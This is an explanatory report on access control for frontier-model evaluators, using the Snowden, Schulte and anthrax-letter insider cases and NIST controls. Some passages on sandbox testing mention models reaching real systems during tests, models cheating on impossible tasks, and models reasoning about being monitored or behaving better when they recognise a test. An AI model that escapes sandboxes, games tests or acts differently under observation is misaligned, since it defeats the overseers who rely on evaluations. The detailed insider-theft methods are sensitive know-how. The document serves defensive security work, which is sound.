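# Least privilege and separation of duties for staff who evaluate frontier AI models

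## Who tests frontier models, what access they hold, and how access can be limited

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers test these models before release, and often during training, to learn whether they could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The people and organisations that do this testing are called evaluators, and some work for the developer while others come from outside. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites both its own suite of cyber tests and testing by METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) names SecureBio and Faculty.ai as sources of biology tests.

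Evaluators need access that ordinary users do not have. Many work with a reduced-safeguard model, which runs without some of the refusals, filters or monitoring in the public product. Some can reach the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. Some build the sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a model can act during tests without reaching other systems. Some share deployment controls, which are the powers to release a model, change its safeguards, restrict its use or shut it down. Each kind of access has legitimate uses, but combining them creates risk, because a person who holds several may be able to cause harm, on purpose or by accident, that no colleague can stop or even see.

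Computer security has two old rules for such cases. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. Both rules can leave an evaluator with too little access to find the danger she is looking for.

### A day's testing and the access it takes

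An evaluator who measures how well a new model can attack computer systems tests it in a sandbox. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices, published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after Claude models had reached real systems during tests. Under these practices, the sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, the interface through which programs send a model inputs and receive its outputs, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator verifies this set-up before every evaluation. She also has the model probe the sandbox for weaknesses and try to escape, under close supervision, and she confirms that each task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it.

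Next she picks which version of the model to test. Developers save copies, called snapshots, at several points in training, and evaluators compare them. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested snapshots with safety training, "helpful-only" snapshots without it, and the release candidate. The evaluator connects the chosen version to a harness, a program that lets the model run commands and work over many steps. Then she starts what may be thousands of runs. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes outside its permitted scope, the monitor ends it and alerts a person.

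Much of the evaluator's remaining work is reading transcripts together with reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards its answer. Scores can mislead because the model may have failed when a tool broke, or succeeded by cheating. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra (a system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests), OpenAI measures how often the model reasons in these traces about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Without the traces, an evaluator could hardly tell a model that behaves well from one that has noticed it is being tested.

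Finally, she compares the scores with thresholds set in advance and writes up the results, which managers use to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Anyone who can edit the results can therefore hide a danger or invent one without touching the model.

The evaluator did not need a copy of the weights for any of this day's work. Black-box access is permission only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. She had more than that, since she also saw reasoning traces and could choose among versions. Other studies need white-box access, which is permission to inspect or change a model's internals. Researchers use it to examine the computation behind an answer, or to train the model further and see what it can then do. White-box access does not require a copy of the weights either, because the developer can run the inspection on its own machines and share only the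 results.

Giving evaluators too little access is also a mistake. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside testing into access levels. At the lowest, evaluators get black-box access, limited information and minimal time, and according to the paper they can be expected to find only obvious vulnerabilities. The paper describes this level as suitable for a minor update to an existing model, or for a new model that poses little systemic risk.

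### Why the tests use reduced-safeguard models

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can accomplish, or enable someone to accomplish, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Testing a model with its safeguards on mostly shows whether the safeguards hold. If the model refuses to write attack code, the evaluator learns that it refused that request, but not whether it could have written the code. The public versions of Claude also run behind classifiers, separate programs that read inputs and outputs and block prohibited cyber work in real time. Anthropic reduces these for cyber evaluators so that they can measure capability accurately.

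The hidden ability matters because safeguards fail. A user may find a prompt that gets past them, and someone who steals the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without the classifiers. A developer also has to know what a model can do before deciding how strong its safeguards must be. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing models both with and without safeguards, and finds that companies' published evaluations rarely cover both. Both tests are needed to show whether the safeguards work and what the model could produce if they failed.

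Developers also supply some customers with a version that has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and, without some of the safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners.

An evaluator's account is worth stealing because it gives an intruder a capable model that refuses less, without needing the weights. The developer can cancel the account within minutes of noticing the intrusion and read the logs to see what the intruder did. If someone copies the weights to their own computers, the developer can't shut off the model or see how it is used. Developers therefore have good reason to treat account access and weight access separately, even when the same person seems to deserve both.

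### Least privilege, two keys and divided duties

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the standard statement of these ideas. It proposed eight design principles for systems that many people share, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. One of them is least privilege, which means that every user and every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves investigators with fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. For example, if an evaluator's account can send prompts but cannot read the weights, investigators of a weight leak can rule out that account.

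Another principle is separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with making this observation in 1973, and give bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. The everyday form is two-person control, which requires two authorised people to approve an action or be present for it.

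Their paper also has a warning for anyone who draws up a list of permissions. To determine whether a user, O'Hara, can read a file, one must check whether he has permission now, whether he can change the permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on up. An evaluator who has no access to the weights but can edit the access list can grant themselves access.

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea from locks to office procedure. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, retell their example of a company buying goods, which involves placing the order, checking the invoice against it, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorising payment. Assigning each task to a different person would be safest, but a workable policy might require at least three people and insist only that whoever places an order never authorises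 payment for it. Clark and Wilson reasoned that a computer holds only what people have typed in and can't check it against the goods in the warehouse, so the way to keep the records accurate is to have different people supply the parts. They also suggested choosing those people at random so that two conspirators could not count on working on the same order, as Simon and Zurko (1997) note in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*.

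Test results have much the same weakness as warehouse records. A manager who reads that a model failed to break into any of forty target machines cannot tell from the report whether the machines were switched on, but a second person can find out by rerunning a few of the tests.

### Never both roles, or never both on the same task

Organisations can separate duties in two ways. Under static separation, a person may never hold two conflicting roles. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both but not use both on the same task. For example, a clerk can prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but can't issue a cheque for a voucher he prepared. Simon and Zurko find static separation simple but unrealistic, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in both roles.

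In a testing team, a static rule might bar every evaluator from the group that can export weights. A dynamic rule might let two engineers both build and inspect sandboxes, as long as neither inspects their own. The static rule seems right when a single misuse can't be undone, such as the theft of a copy of the weights. When the danger is an unnoticed mistake and only a few people understand the system, the dynamic rule allows more checking with the same staff.

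Either can fail through careless drafting. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses permission to place orders, and then receives permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, though he never held both permissions at once. Similarly, an evaluator who writes a reassuring report in March and joins the release committee in April could help approve a release based on their own report. An organisation can prevent this by closing a person's open tasks before changing their role, or by keeping a history of who did what and checking it. Li and colleagues also note that a ban on combining roles achieves nothing if a single role already includes every permission the task needs. An administrator account with full permissions is the obvious example.

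These ideas are now standard controls, listed in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), last amended in August 2025. Three of its entries matter most here.

AC-6, NIST's least-privilege control, covers both users and the programs that act for them. Under its optional additions, organisations log each use of a privileged function, regularly review whether people still need their privileges, and make administrators use an ordinary account for ordinary work. Another addition forbids privileged access by people from outside the organisation. But NIST counts contractors, guest researchers and staff on loan as insiders if the organisation gives them a status equivalent to an employee's, so the ban need not apply to an outside evaluator who works within a developer.

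AC-5, the control for separation of duties, says an organisation must write down which duties it will separate and then set its access permissions to match. For example, NIST says the people who administer access should not also administer the audit logs, which applies directly to model evaluation. It also advises reviewing permissions across all systems, since permissions that are harmless in each system can be dangerous in combination.

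NIST's control AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two people to approve an action. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where safety depends on an immediate response. For an AI developer, this suggests requiring two people to copy the weights or open a sandbox to the internet, but letting one person halt a model that is attacking something.

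NIST's catalogue of controls leaves some details for each organisation to decide, including which commands need two people. RAND, a US research organisation, has been more specific about securing model weights and defines a series of security levels, but a developer that adopts NIST's controls still has to decide which of an evaluator's powers to divide between people.

### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

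An insider is anyone with authorised access who could cause harm deliberately, by mistake or because someone else took over their account. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones. Security Magazine classes insiders as malicious, negligent or compromised, and extends the term to contractors, vendors and AI agents that work with delegated privileges. These categories matter because a remedy for one often does little about another.

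More training won't stop a malicious evaluator, who already knows the rules and means to break them. Organizations can reduce her opportunity by giving fewer people access, requiring a second approver for the most harmful actions, keeping logs she cannot alter, and promptly removing access when someone leaves. CISA's revised guide of September 2026 adds material on involuntary departures, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

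A careless evaluator means well but makes a slip, such as leaving a network connection open. Vetting will not identify this person, because there is no bad intent. *Malicious Insider Threats*, a research summary, separates honest mistakes, which better training and procedures may prevent, from negligence, which may call for more engaged staff. Safe defaults help with both. If a sandbox has no network access until someone deliberately enables it, forgetting a step leaves it disconnected. A second reviewer helps only if they check the actual setup themselves, because two engineers who rely on the same wrong diagram will approve the same open connection.

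In the compromised case, someone else is using the account of an evaluator who has done nothing wrong. However loyal and careful she is, the possible harm depends on how much the account can do and for how long. NIST has controls for this as well. Organisations can remove temporary accounts automatically after a fixed period, watch for use at odd hours or from odd places, and disable an account within a set time once they discover a serious risk. An outside tester with a two-week project should have an account that expires automatically after two weeks.

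During an incident, the security team may not know whether it is dealing with malice, a simple mistake or a stolen account. These are very hard to tell apart when legitimate credentials are in use, according to Rex Booth, head of information security at the identity-security company SailPoint, in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. That favours limits that work whatever the cause. Least privilege is one such limit, but two-person control is a less certain one, as some arithmetic shows.

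### How much the number of people matters

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year, independently of everyone else. With *n* people and a yearly chance *p* for each, the chance that at least one turns malicious is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each person can copy the weights alone, a single malicious person could steal them.

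Under two-person control, a thief needs a partner. The chance that at least two holders turn malicious in a given year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which subtracts the probabilities of having no malicious holder and exactly one from 1.

| People with access | Chance of at least one malicious holder (enough under sole access) | Chance of at least two (needed under two-person control) |
|---|---|---|
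| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Cutting the access list from 200 people to 20 reduces risk about as much as keeping all 200 and requiring two of them to act together. Doing both reduces it nearly a thousandfold. The two measures reinforce each other because a conspiracy then needs a pair, and a tenfold cut in people reduces the number of possible pairs about a hundredfold, from 19,900 to 190.

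The figures for two-person control overstate the risk in one respect, because two malicious people among 200 may never learn of each other, and rotation makes them less likely to be on duty together. But the figures also depend on honest approvers really checking what they approve. In its review of training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers, none of them malicious, had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. An approver with the same habit would reduce two-person control to one-person control, and the risk for 200 people would rise from 1.7% towards 18%.

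Independence is the weakest assumption. An attacker who breaks into the system that manages logins may capture two approvers' accounts as easily as one. Two colleagues may also fall out with their employer over the same decision, or come under pressure from the same government. If such shared causes had a 0.5% chance each year of compromising two of the 20 people at once, that risk alone would be more than 25 times the 0.02% in the table. Two approvers from different teams, with separately managed accounts, therefore give more protection than two friends at neighbouring desks, though the formula gives the same risk for both pairs.

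### Three pairings to judge

Every evaluator must have the power to test, but whether the same person should also hold any of three other powers is still to be decided.

Testing with a copy of the weights allows the deepest study of a model, but it also lets a person keep the model permanently. The case for providing a copy depends on how much evaluators find with it that they would miss with white-box access on the developer's own machines.

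When the same person designs a test and controls its sandbox, error is a bigger worry than theft. She knows best what the test environment needs and can repair it quickly when a run fails. But she is poorly placed to notice her own wrong assumption about where the network ends, and the model may find the mistake before she does.

An evaluator who can both test a model and control its deployment makes the finding and decides what to do about it. Evaluators who will have to answer for a delayed launch have a reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably, and those who can block a launch alone may do so based on a result that nobody else has checked. But an evaluator without deployment controls who sees a model do something dangerous can only send a message and wait.

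## How the NSA and CIA changed staff access after the Snowden and Schulte leaks

In the 2010s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) each lost a large archive to a single insider, and then tried to change what their technical staff could do alone. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied documents from the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, in 2012 and 2013. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the agency's hacking tools in 2016. Both men started from privileges they held for ordinary work, and investigators later published detailed accounts of how those privileges combined.

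### Why one administrator was enough

Snowden was a system administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii. The documents he took were in a file-sharing area on the agency's intranet, where analysts could read and discuss them. Two officials explained in NPR's *Officials* (2013) that anyone with the right top-secret clearance could open them. One official said Snowden "wasn't that clever" and "did his job," which included moving especially sensitive files from there to a more secure location. Colleagues who saw him moving files therefore had no reason to object.

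The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes how Snowden collected the files. He began with two bulk-download programs that the NSA kept on its networks for administrators, and wrote simple scripts to feed them lists of web pages. He then used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives. According to the committee, he also asked several colleagues for their login details, which gave him files that his own account could not open. He saved what he found on his own network drive. When a fellow administrator noticed how full that drive was and asked about it, Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. The NSA's automatic alerts also missed the copying, because moving large amounts of data was normal for him.

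Snowden still had to get the files out of the building. The Hawaii site was replacing desktop computers with virtual ones that ran on central servers, but he asked to keep a physical computer at his desk and needed no special approval. The committee calls this the loophole he exploited. When he changed jobs in March 2013, his new desk had no physical computer, so he drove twenty minutes back to the old one after hours, though his new job gave him no reason to visit that building.

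By the committee's count, Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents. He and other critics reject the committee's conclusions, which The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) describes as widely criticised for bias. The dispute is largely about his motives, but the committee's account of how his job gave him cover agrees with what NSA officials had told NPR three years earlier.

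Snowden could take the documents alone because no step in finding, copying or removing them required anyone else to act, and most of what colleagues could see him do fit his job description. The committee thought that fairly simple changes would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. It listed automatic detection of misused download tools, disabling removable storage for staff who didn't need it, and two-person control over transfers to removable storage.

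An AI developer would have similar trouble spotting a dishonest evaluator only by how much data they copy. An evaluator who runs thousands of tests a week and saves every transcript can copy many files before the traffic looks unusual. In that case, restricting where files can be copied is more useful than an alarm triggered by the number of files.

### Fewer administrators, working in pairs

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, The Washington Times (2013) reported. That August he said he was working to cut the number by 90%, according to Fox News' *NSA head says agency working to reduce leaks* (2013). Software would take over much of the administrators' work. He also announced a "two-man rule" that let administrators access or move key information only with a second administrator present. Bruce Schneier's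 *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix.

Lonny Anderson, the NSA's chief technology officer, told NPR that the agency had also confined removable storage to areas under two-person control. He said it would tag sensitive documents so that only people with an approved need could open them and supervisors could see what those people did with them.

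The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of Alexander's two main remedies, cutting the number of administrators and requiring two to act together. With the same illustrative 0.1% yearly chance per person, the chance of at least one malicious administrator is 63% among 1,000 and about 10% among 100. Under a two-person rule, at least two administrators would have to be malicious, and the chance of that is 26% among 1,000 and about 0.5% among 100. On these numbers, a two-person rule alone is weak protection for a very large group, and cutting staff reduces the risk more.

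But the two remedies are hard to combine, because a two-person rule requires two administrators for a task that used to need one, while the planned cut would leave only a tenth as many administrators. Automation was supposed to make up for the lost staff. It also moves privileges from administrators to programs, so the people who most need monitoring become those who can alter the programs.

### What auditors found in 2016

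After the Snowden leak, the NSA drew up 40 security measures, called "Secure the Net", and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had finished 34. The Department of Defense Inspector General visited four sites to check seven of the measures that dealt with privileged access. It reported in August 2016 that two of the seven were working as intended.

| Measure | Auditors' verdict | What they found |
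|---|---|---|
| New model for administrator access | Effective | Tiers of access tied to assigned tasks |
| Count of administrators | Effective | The NSA had reviewed who held privileges and removed some |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial | Some high-risk users not covered |
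| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Not fully in place |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | Numbers rose after an initial purge |
| Fewer staff authorised to move data on removable storage | Not effective | Numbers rose over the next 12 months |

The NSA's failure to reduce its number of privileged users began with bad records. Before the Snowden leak, the agency did not know how many it had. Officials said they had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet that they no longer had. After the leak, the agency removed some users' privileges and made them reapply with a justification. It then counted the difference between its earlier estimate and the new total as a reduction, though it had no documents to support the estimate. The auditors thought the agency should have made cuts from the new total, but the number of privileged users kept rising.

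Unlocked racks can defeat a two-person rule, because two people may enter the room together and, if nobody oversees what happens there, either can tamper with the equipment while the other is busy. The auditors found weak oversight of people and equipment inside the rooms. The rule for server rooms would also have done little about Snowden, who copied files at a desk, so the relevant rule in his case was the one for removable storage.

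In 2018 the NSA's inspector general found that the agency still had not properly implemented two-person controls for data centres and equipment rooms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) reports the same shortcoming almost nine years after Alexander announced the two-person rule.

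In its reply to the 2016 audit, the NSA called its progress a "good news story" and said it had acted urgently while keeping a complex network running. It also objected that nobody could eliminate insider risk entirely, and the auditors agreed. The audits measured whether the agency had carried out its plans, so they don't show how many leaks the finished measures prevented, but they give reason to doubt an organisation's own statement that a control is complete. A developer that says it has restricted access to its most dangerous models should be able to list who had access before the change and who has it now.

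### How Schulte got his privileges back

The CIA's case involved a much smaller group. Schulte wrote software in the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds tools for breaking into foreign computers. The developers worked on a separate network called DevLAN. DevLAN had its own administrators, a unit known as ISB, according to trial testimony transcribed by Southern District Reporters. But for a time Schulte was also an administrator of one of the servers he and his colleagues used to develop their tools.

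The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* reports, based on court documents, that managers moved Schulte to a different branch in March 2016 after he had a dispute with another developer, and that he lost his rights over a project. In April he used his administrator powers to restore those rights. Saltzer and Schroeder warned of this danger in 1975.

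The CIA noticed, warned Schulte, and ordered that administrator privileges pass from the developers to another division. That was a sound separation of duties, but Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on a server before losing his privileges, and it stayed open. On the evening of 20 April, after other developers had left, he used it to restore his access, break into the backups and copy the archive of tools. He then returned the system to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. A court convicted him of the theft in 2022.

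Removing an evaluator from the list of permitted users stops new logins, but existing sessions and keys, and programs that are already running, may keep the old rights. Whoever revokes access has to end those too, ideally before telling the evaluator. Schulte could not have erased the logs from the server he controlled if they had been sent to a machine that no developer could administer.

### A network built for speed

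The CIA did not learn of the loss until WikiLeaks announced it in March 2017, nearly a year later. An internal task force investigated, and Senator Ron Wyden's office released a redacted part of its report in 2020, after prosecutors had used it as evidence. The *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range was so wide because the CIA had not monitored DevLAN's users or kept adequate audit records. The task force admitted that if the thief had quietly given the data to a hostile state, the agency might still not know.

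DevLAN's users shared administrator-level passwords. Most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, so access to one could mean access to many. DevLAN had no effective controls on removable storage, and old data remained available to users indefinitely. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". It also noted that DevLAN had met every agency requirement in force at the time. For years the CIA had let teams run such "mission systems" outside its main computer department for speed, and had set its security rules mainly for the office network. Its extra personnel reviews for "privileged users" covered administrators on that network but not the tool developers.

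The archive's "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools and their source code, was better protected than the rest. The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. WikiLeaks had published older versions of the tools even though the newer ones were easier to use, and the folder's size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. This suggests that a compartment can limit a loss even on a badly run network, though the task force partly inferred what WikiLeaks lacked from what it had not published.

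The task force recommended extra protection for offensive tools, including "segmentation of knowledge, tools, and people" and strict need-to-know access. It also found that no single officer had the power to ensure that every system was built securely and kept secure, so nobody was accountable for this system's security failures.

### How far an AI testing team resembles the CIA's developers

A team that measures how well a model can attack computers is much like Schulte's branch. It is small and skilled, works to deadlines, and often runs its own machines because the company's standard ones don't suit the work. Its members write harnesses that make a model better at attacking, and they keep transcripts in which some of the attacks succeed. Those files are worth stealing. The arrangement that led to the CIA leak, in which a developer also administered the server holding everyone's work, is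 easy for such a team to drift into because the person who builds the harness is usually the quickest at fixing the server.

The NSA and CIA cases most closely resemble that of a company researcher who can copy model weights or administer the computers that store them. They are much less like that of an evaluator who uses the model through an account. CIA developers needed source code to build their tools, and a copy of a finished tool worked outside the agency. An evaluator's account doesn't give her a comparable copy of the model. If Schulte could only have run the tools on a server someone else controlled, he could have misused them until someone noticed, but he would have had little to give WikiLeaks.

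The CIA had reason to hide nearly everything about its hacking work, because a tool that depends on an unknown flaw loses much of its value once the target learns of the flaw. But a team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities mainly produces findings, and copying all of the CIA's secrecy would withhold them from the people who decide on a model's release, who need them, and from the public, which needs many of them.

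### What a larger collection of cases can show

Snowden and Schulte may not be typical of insiders in general, since they are famous partly because their leaks were so large. The CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has collected insider incidents for more than two decades. Its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* recommends least privilege and separation of duties for everyone, with stricter access controls and monitoring for privileged users. In 2005 CERT and the US Secret Service published a study of 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders. Most of the saboteurs had received administrator or similar privileges when hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked. Some used shared accounts or secret ones they had created earlier. Schulte's hidden session was similar, and the remedy is to remove access promptly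 and completely.

Such a collection shows how attacks unfold and which warnings managers missed. It cannot be used to estimate how likely an administrator is to turn malicious, because it counts offenders but not loyal administrators. If most known saboteurs once had high privileges, the reason may only be that such privileges let people do noticeable damage.

The collection also contains only detected cases. Sabotage is usually noticed when systems stop working, and a leak to the press is public by design, but a careful thief who sells a copy to a foreign government may never be discovered. The CIA's admission about its own loss shows how much the collection could be missing. Attempts that a control prevented or deterred are mostly absent too, so the case files may contain many examples of controls failing and few of controls succeeding. For AI developers, a short list of known weight thefts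 would therefore be weak evidence that few have happened.

### The case against tighter access

The strictest access rules would have kept the NSA's documents from Snowden, but also from many analysts who had good reason to read them. American agencies had widened access to their files because they had failed to share information before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers, had a US visa, but he went onto a watchlist only in late August 2001. When an FBI agent in New York then asked to join the search for him, headquarters refused, citing rules that separated intelligence work from criminal investigations. The 9/11 Commission found that the officials had misunderstood those rules, which did not bar the agent from searching for him.

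After the September 11 attacks, wider access to secrets became official policy. Anderson wrote in SBS's *Comment* that 70% of the NSA's staff had joined under that policy by the time of Snowden's leak. The policy also led to the file-sharing area that Snowden copied from. In its reply to the 2016 audit, the NSA still cited "need to share versus need to know" as one of the demands that made its systems hard to secure. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the agency, told NPR that sharing information quickly and protecting it are both essential, and that policy has to consider both.

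I would not be fair to the objection to treat it as a complaint about convenience.

The failures before 2001 were failures to find a danger, and evaluators also have to find dangers. One team might learn that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. If access rules keep that finding from the team testing for biological weapons risks, that team may report a falsely reassuring result.

A later leak illustrates the difference between access to a computer system and access to the intelligence on it. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, who maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit, was found to have posted classified documents online. His unit had encouraged support staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture*. The Air Force's inspector general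 judged the practice improper, writing that computer specialists need access to a system to maintain it but "do not require access to intelligence content", as quoted in Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023).

The same distinction lets an AI developer share a lot of information without giving staff the most dangerous powers. Evaluators on different teams can read each other's findings and methods while very few people can copy weights. If the developer encrypts the transcripts stored in a sandbox, an engineer can repair the sandbox without being able to read them. Two-person control still takes up a second person's time, as it does in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and someone who has to request a file may not know that it exists. A developer can reduce the second problem by publishing an internal index of what has been tested and naming a person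 who can grant access within a day. The FBI agent in New York could have joined the search if he had been able to ask someone who knew the rules.

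## The two-person rule in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After seven years the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent more than 20 years working on anthrax vaccines for the US Army. Ivins looked after the batch of spores that the FBI traced the letters to, worked near it alone at night, and advised the investigators. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence against him.

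The case started a long argument among laboratories about whether a second person in the room would stop such a crime. AI developers face much the same question when they decide which of an evaluator's actions need a colleague's approval.

### The FBI's case against Bruce Ivins

Ivins worked at USAMRIID, the Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland. In 1997 he combined spores from another Army site with some of his own to make a highly concentrated batch, labelled RMR-1029, for testing vaccines on animals. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) says that he was its sole custodian and that his colleagues agreed nobody legitimately used it without his knowledge.

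Other people could still reach the batch. Fourteen people had access to the laboratory suite in the weeks of the attacks, and Ivins later told an acquaintance that the batch "wasn't locked up at the time". But only Ivins knew how much it should contain. Investigators found 14 withdrawals that he had not recorded, and about 220 millilitres that his log did not account for. One of his technicians believed the batch had run out, while another believed she was making spores to top it up. Neither could describe the flask. If the institute had asked a second person to confirm that nothing was missing, that person would have had to rely on Ivins's own log.

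According to the building's entry records, Ivins spent less than nine hours in the suite outside working hours from January to July 2001, but more than 31 hours in September. That included over two hours alone on each of the three nights before the first letters could have been mailed. Investigators found no experiment that explained these hours. Ivins said he went there to get away from a difficult home life.

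Genetic testing linked the anthrax in the letters to the flask. The FBI collected 1,070 samples of the same strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad, and tested them for four mutations found in the anthrax from the letters. Eight samples had all four mutations, and all eight came from RMR-1029.

In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this work at the FBI's request. It warned that formal statistics were of limited use in measuring how strongly the matches tied the letters to the flask. It found the genetic results consistent with RMR-1029 as the source, but concluded that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. The prosecutors also relied on Ivins's night hours, his emails and his behaviour during the inquiry, but that evidence was largely circumstantial.

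The institute's controls were weak whether or not Ivins was guilty. If he was innocent, his employer had no independent record that could have cleared him. Limiting access to dangerous material can also protect staff from suspicion. The FBI publicly investigated another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years, and finally excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

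### An adviser who also supplied the evidence

Ivins was one of the few people in the country who understood such material, and the Department of Justice says he played "an integral role" early in the investigation. He examined the spores from a letter and told the FBI they were not "garage" spores, meaning a professional had made them. He also said the spores looked like another researcher's cultures and unlike his own.

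In February 2002 Ivins prepared a sample of RMR-1029 for the FBI's collection. The receiving laboratory rejected it because he had used the wrong kind of tube, and later destroyed it. In April he sent a replacement, which had none of the four mutations. The FBI learned that the first sample had all four only because Paul Keim, a geneticist in Arizona, had kept a duplicate. Investigators then sampled the flask 30 times by the prescribed method and found at least three of the mutations every time. Prosecutors concluded that Ivins had either ignored the instructions in April or deliberately sent a false sample. The National Academies committee also examined the disputed April sample.

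The FBI needed experts like Ivins, but it could have sent someone else to take the samples. He kept his access to the flask until April 2004, two and a half years after the attacks. An AI developer could make the same mistake after a model escapes from a sandbox. The engineer who built the sandbox will be the best person to explain the logs, so someone else should copy them before she starts working with them.

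### Checking the person

Before 2001, American rules on dangerous pathogens dealt mostly with shipping. A 2002 law required laboratories to register if they held any "select agents", the government's term for the pathogens and toxins it considers most threatening. Everyone with access to them must now pass a check of federal databases for criminal convictions, terrorist links and other disqualifying facts.

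Some federal laboratories, including the Army's, added personnel reliability programmes modelled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. These programmes may include background interviews, medical and psychological assessments, drug tests, polygraphs and credit checks. Supervisors keep watching for changes after a person gains access, and staff must report their own problems and those of colleagues.

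In late 2008 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to recommend ways of making people with access to select agents more reliable. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (NSABB, 2009) advised against a mandatory national reliability programme. The board found little evidence that the extra tests could identify someone who meant harm. Debt might make a person easier to bribe, for example, but graduate students and professors have very different finances, and nobody had an objective way to judge reliability from a credit report. The board also feared that talented young scientists would choose fields with fewer rules, and that research would move to countries with weaker rules.

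Also in 2009, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that nobody had evaluated what these programmes cost or achieved. Such an evaluation would be hard because attacks are so rare that even a programme that does nothing could go decades without an incident.

The government later set stricter rules for a short list of "Tier 1" agents, which includes anthrax and Ebola. Since 2012, laboratories that hold these agents have had to assess each person's suitability before granting access and monitor it afterwards. They must also limit entry outside normal hours to people with specific approval. Ivins's night hours had exposed the need for this limit. A developer could grade its controls in the same way, vetting the few people who can copy model weights more closely than the many who test a model through an account.

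### One name for several rules

Two-person control is supposed to work at the moment of a harmful act, whereas vetting is mostly done beforehand. But the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) points out that people in the 2009 debate often meant different things by "two-person control".

| Version | What the second person does | Main drawback |
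|---|---|---|
| One works, one watches | Only observes | Takes up a whole extra person |
| No one works alone | Does their own work nearby | May miss anything well concealed |
| Worker and assistant | Helps with the task | Many experiments don't need two people |
| One inside, one outside | Follows by camera or regular calls | Sees less of the work |

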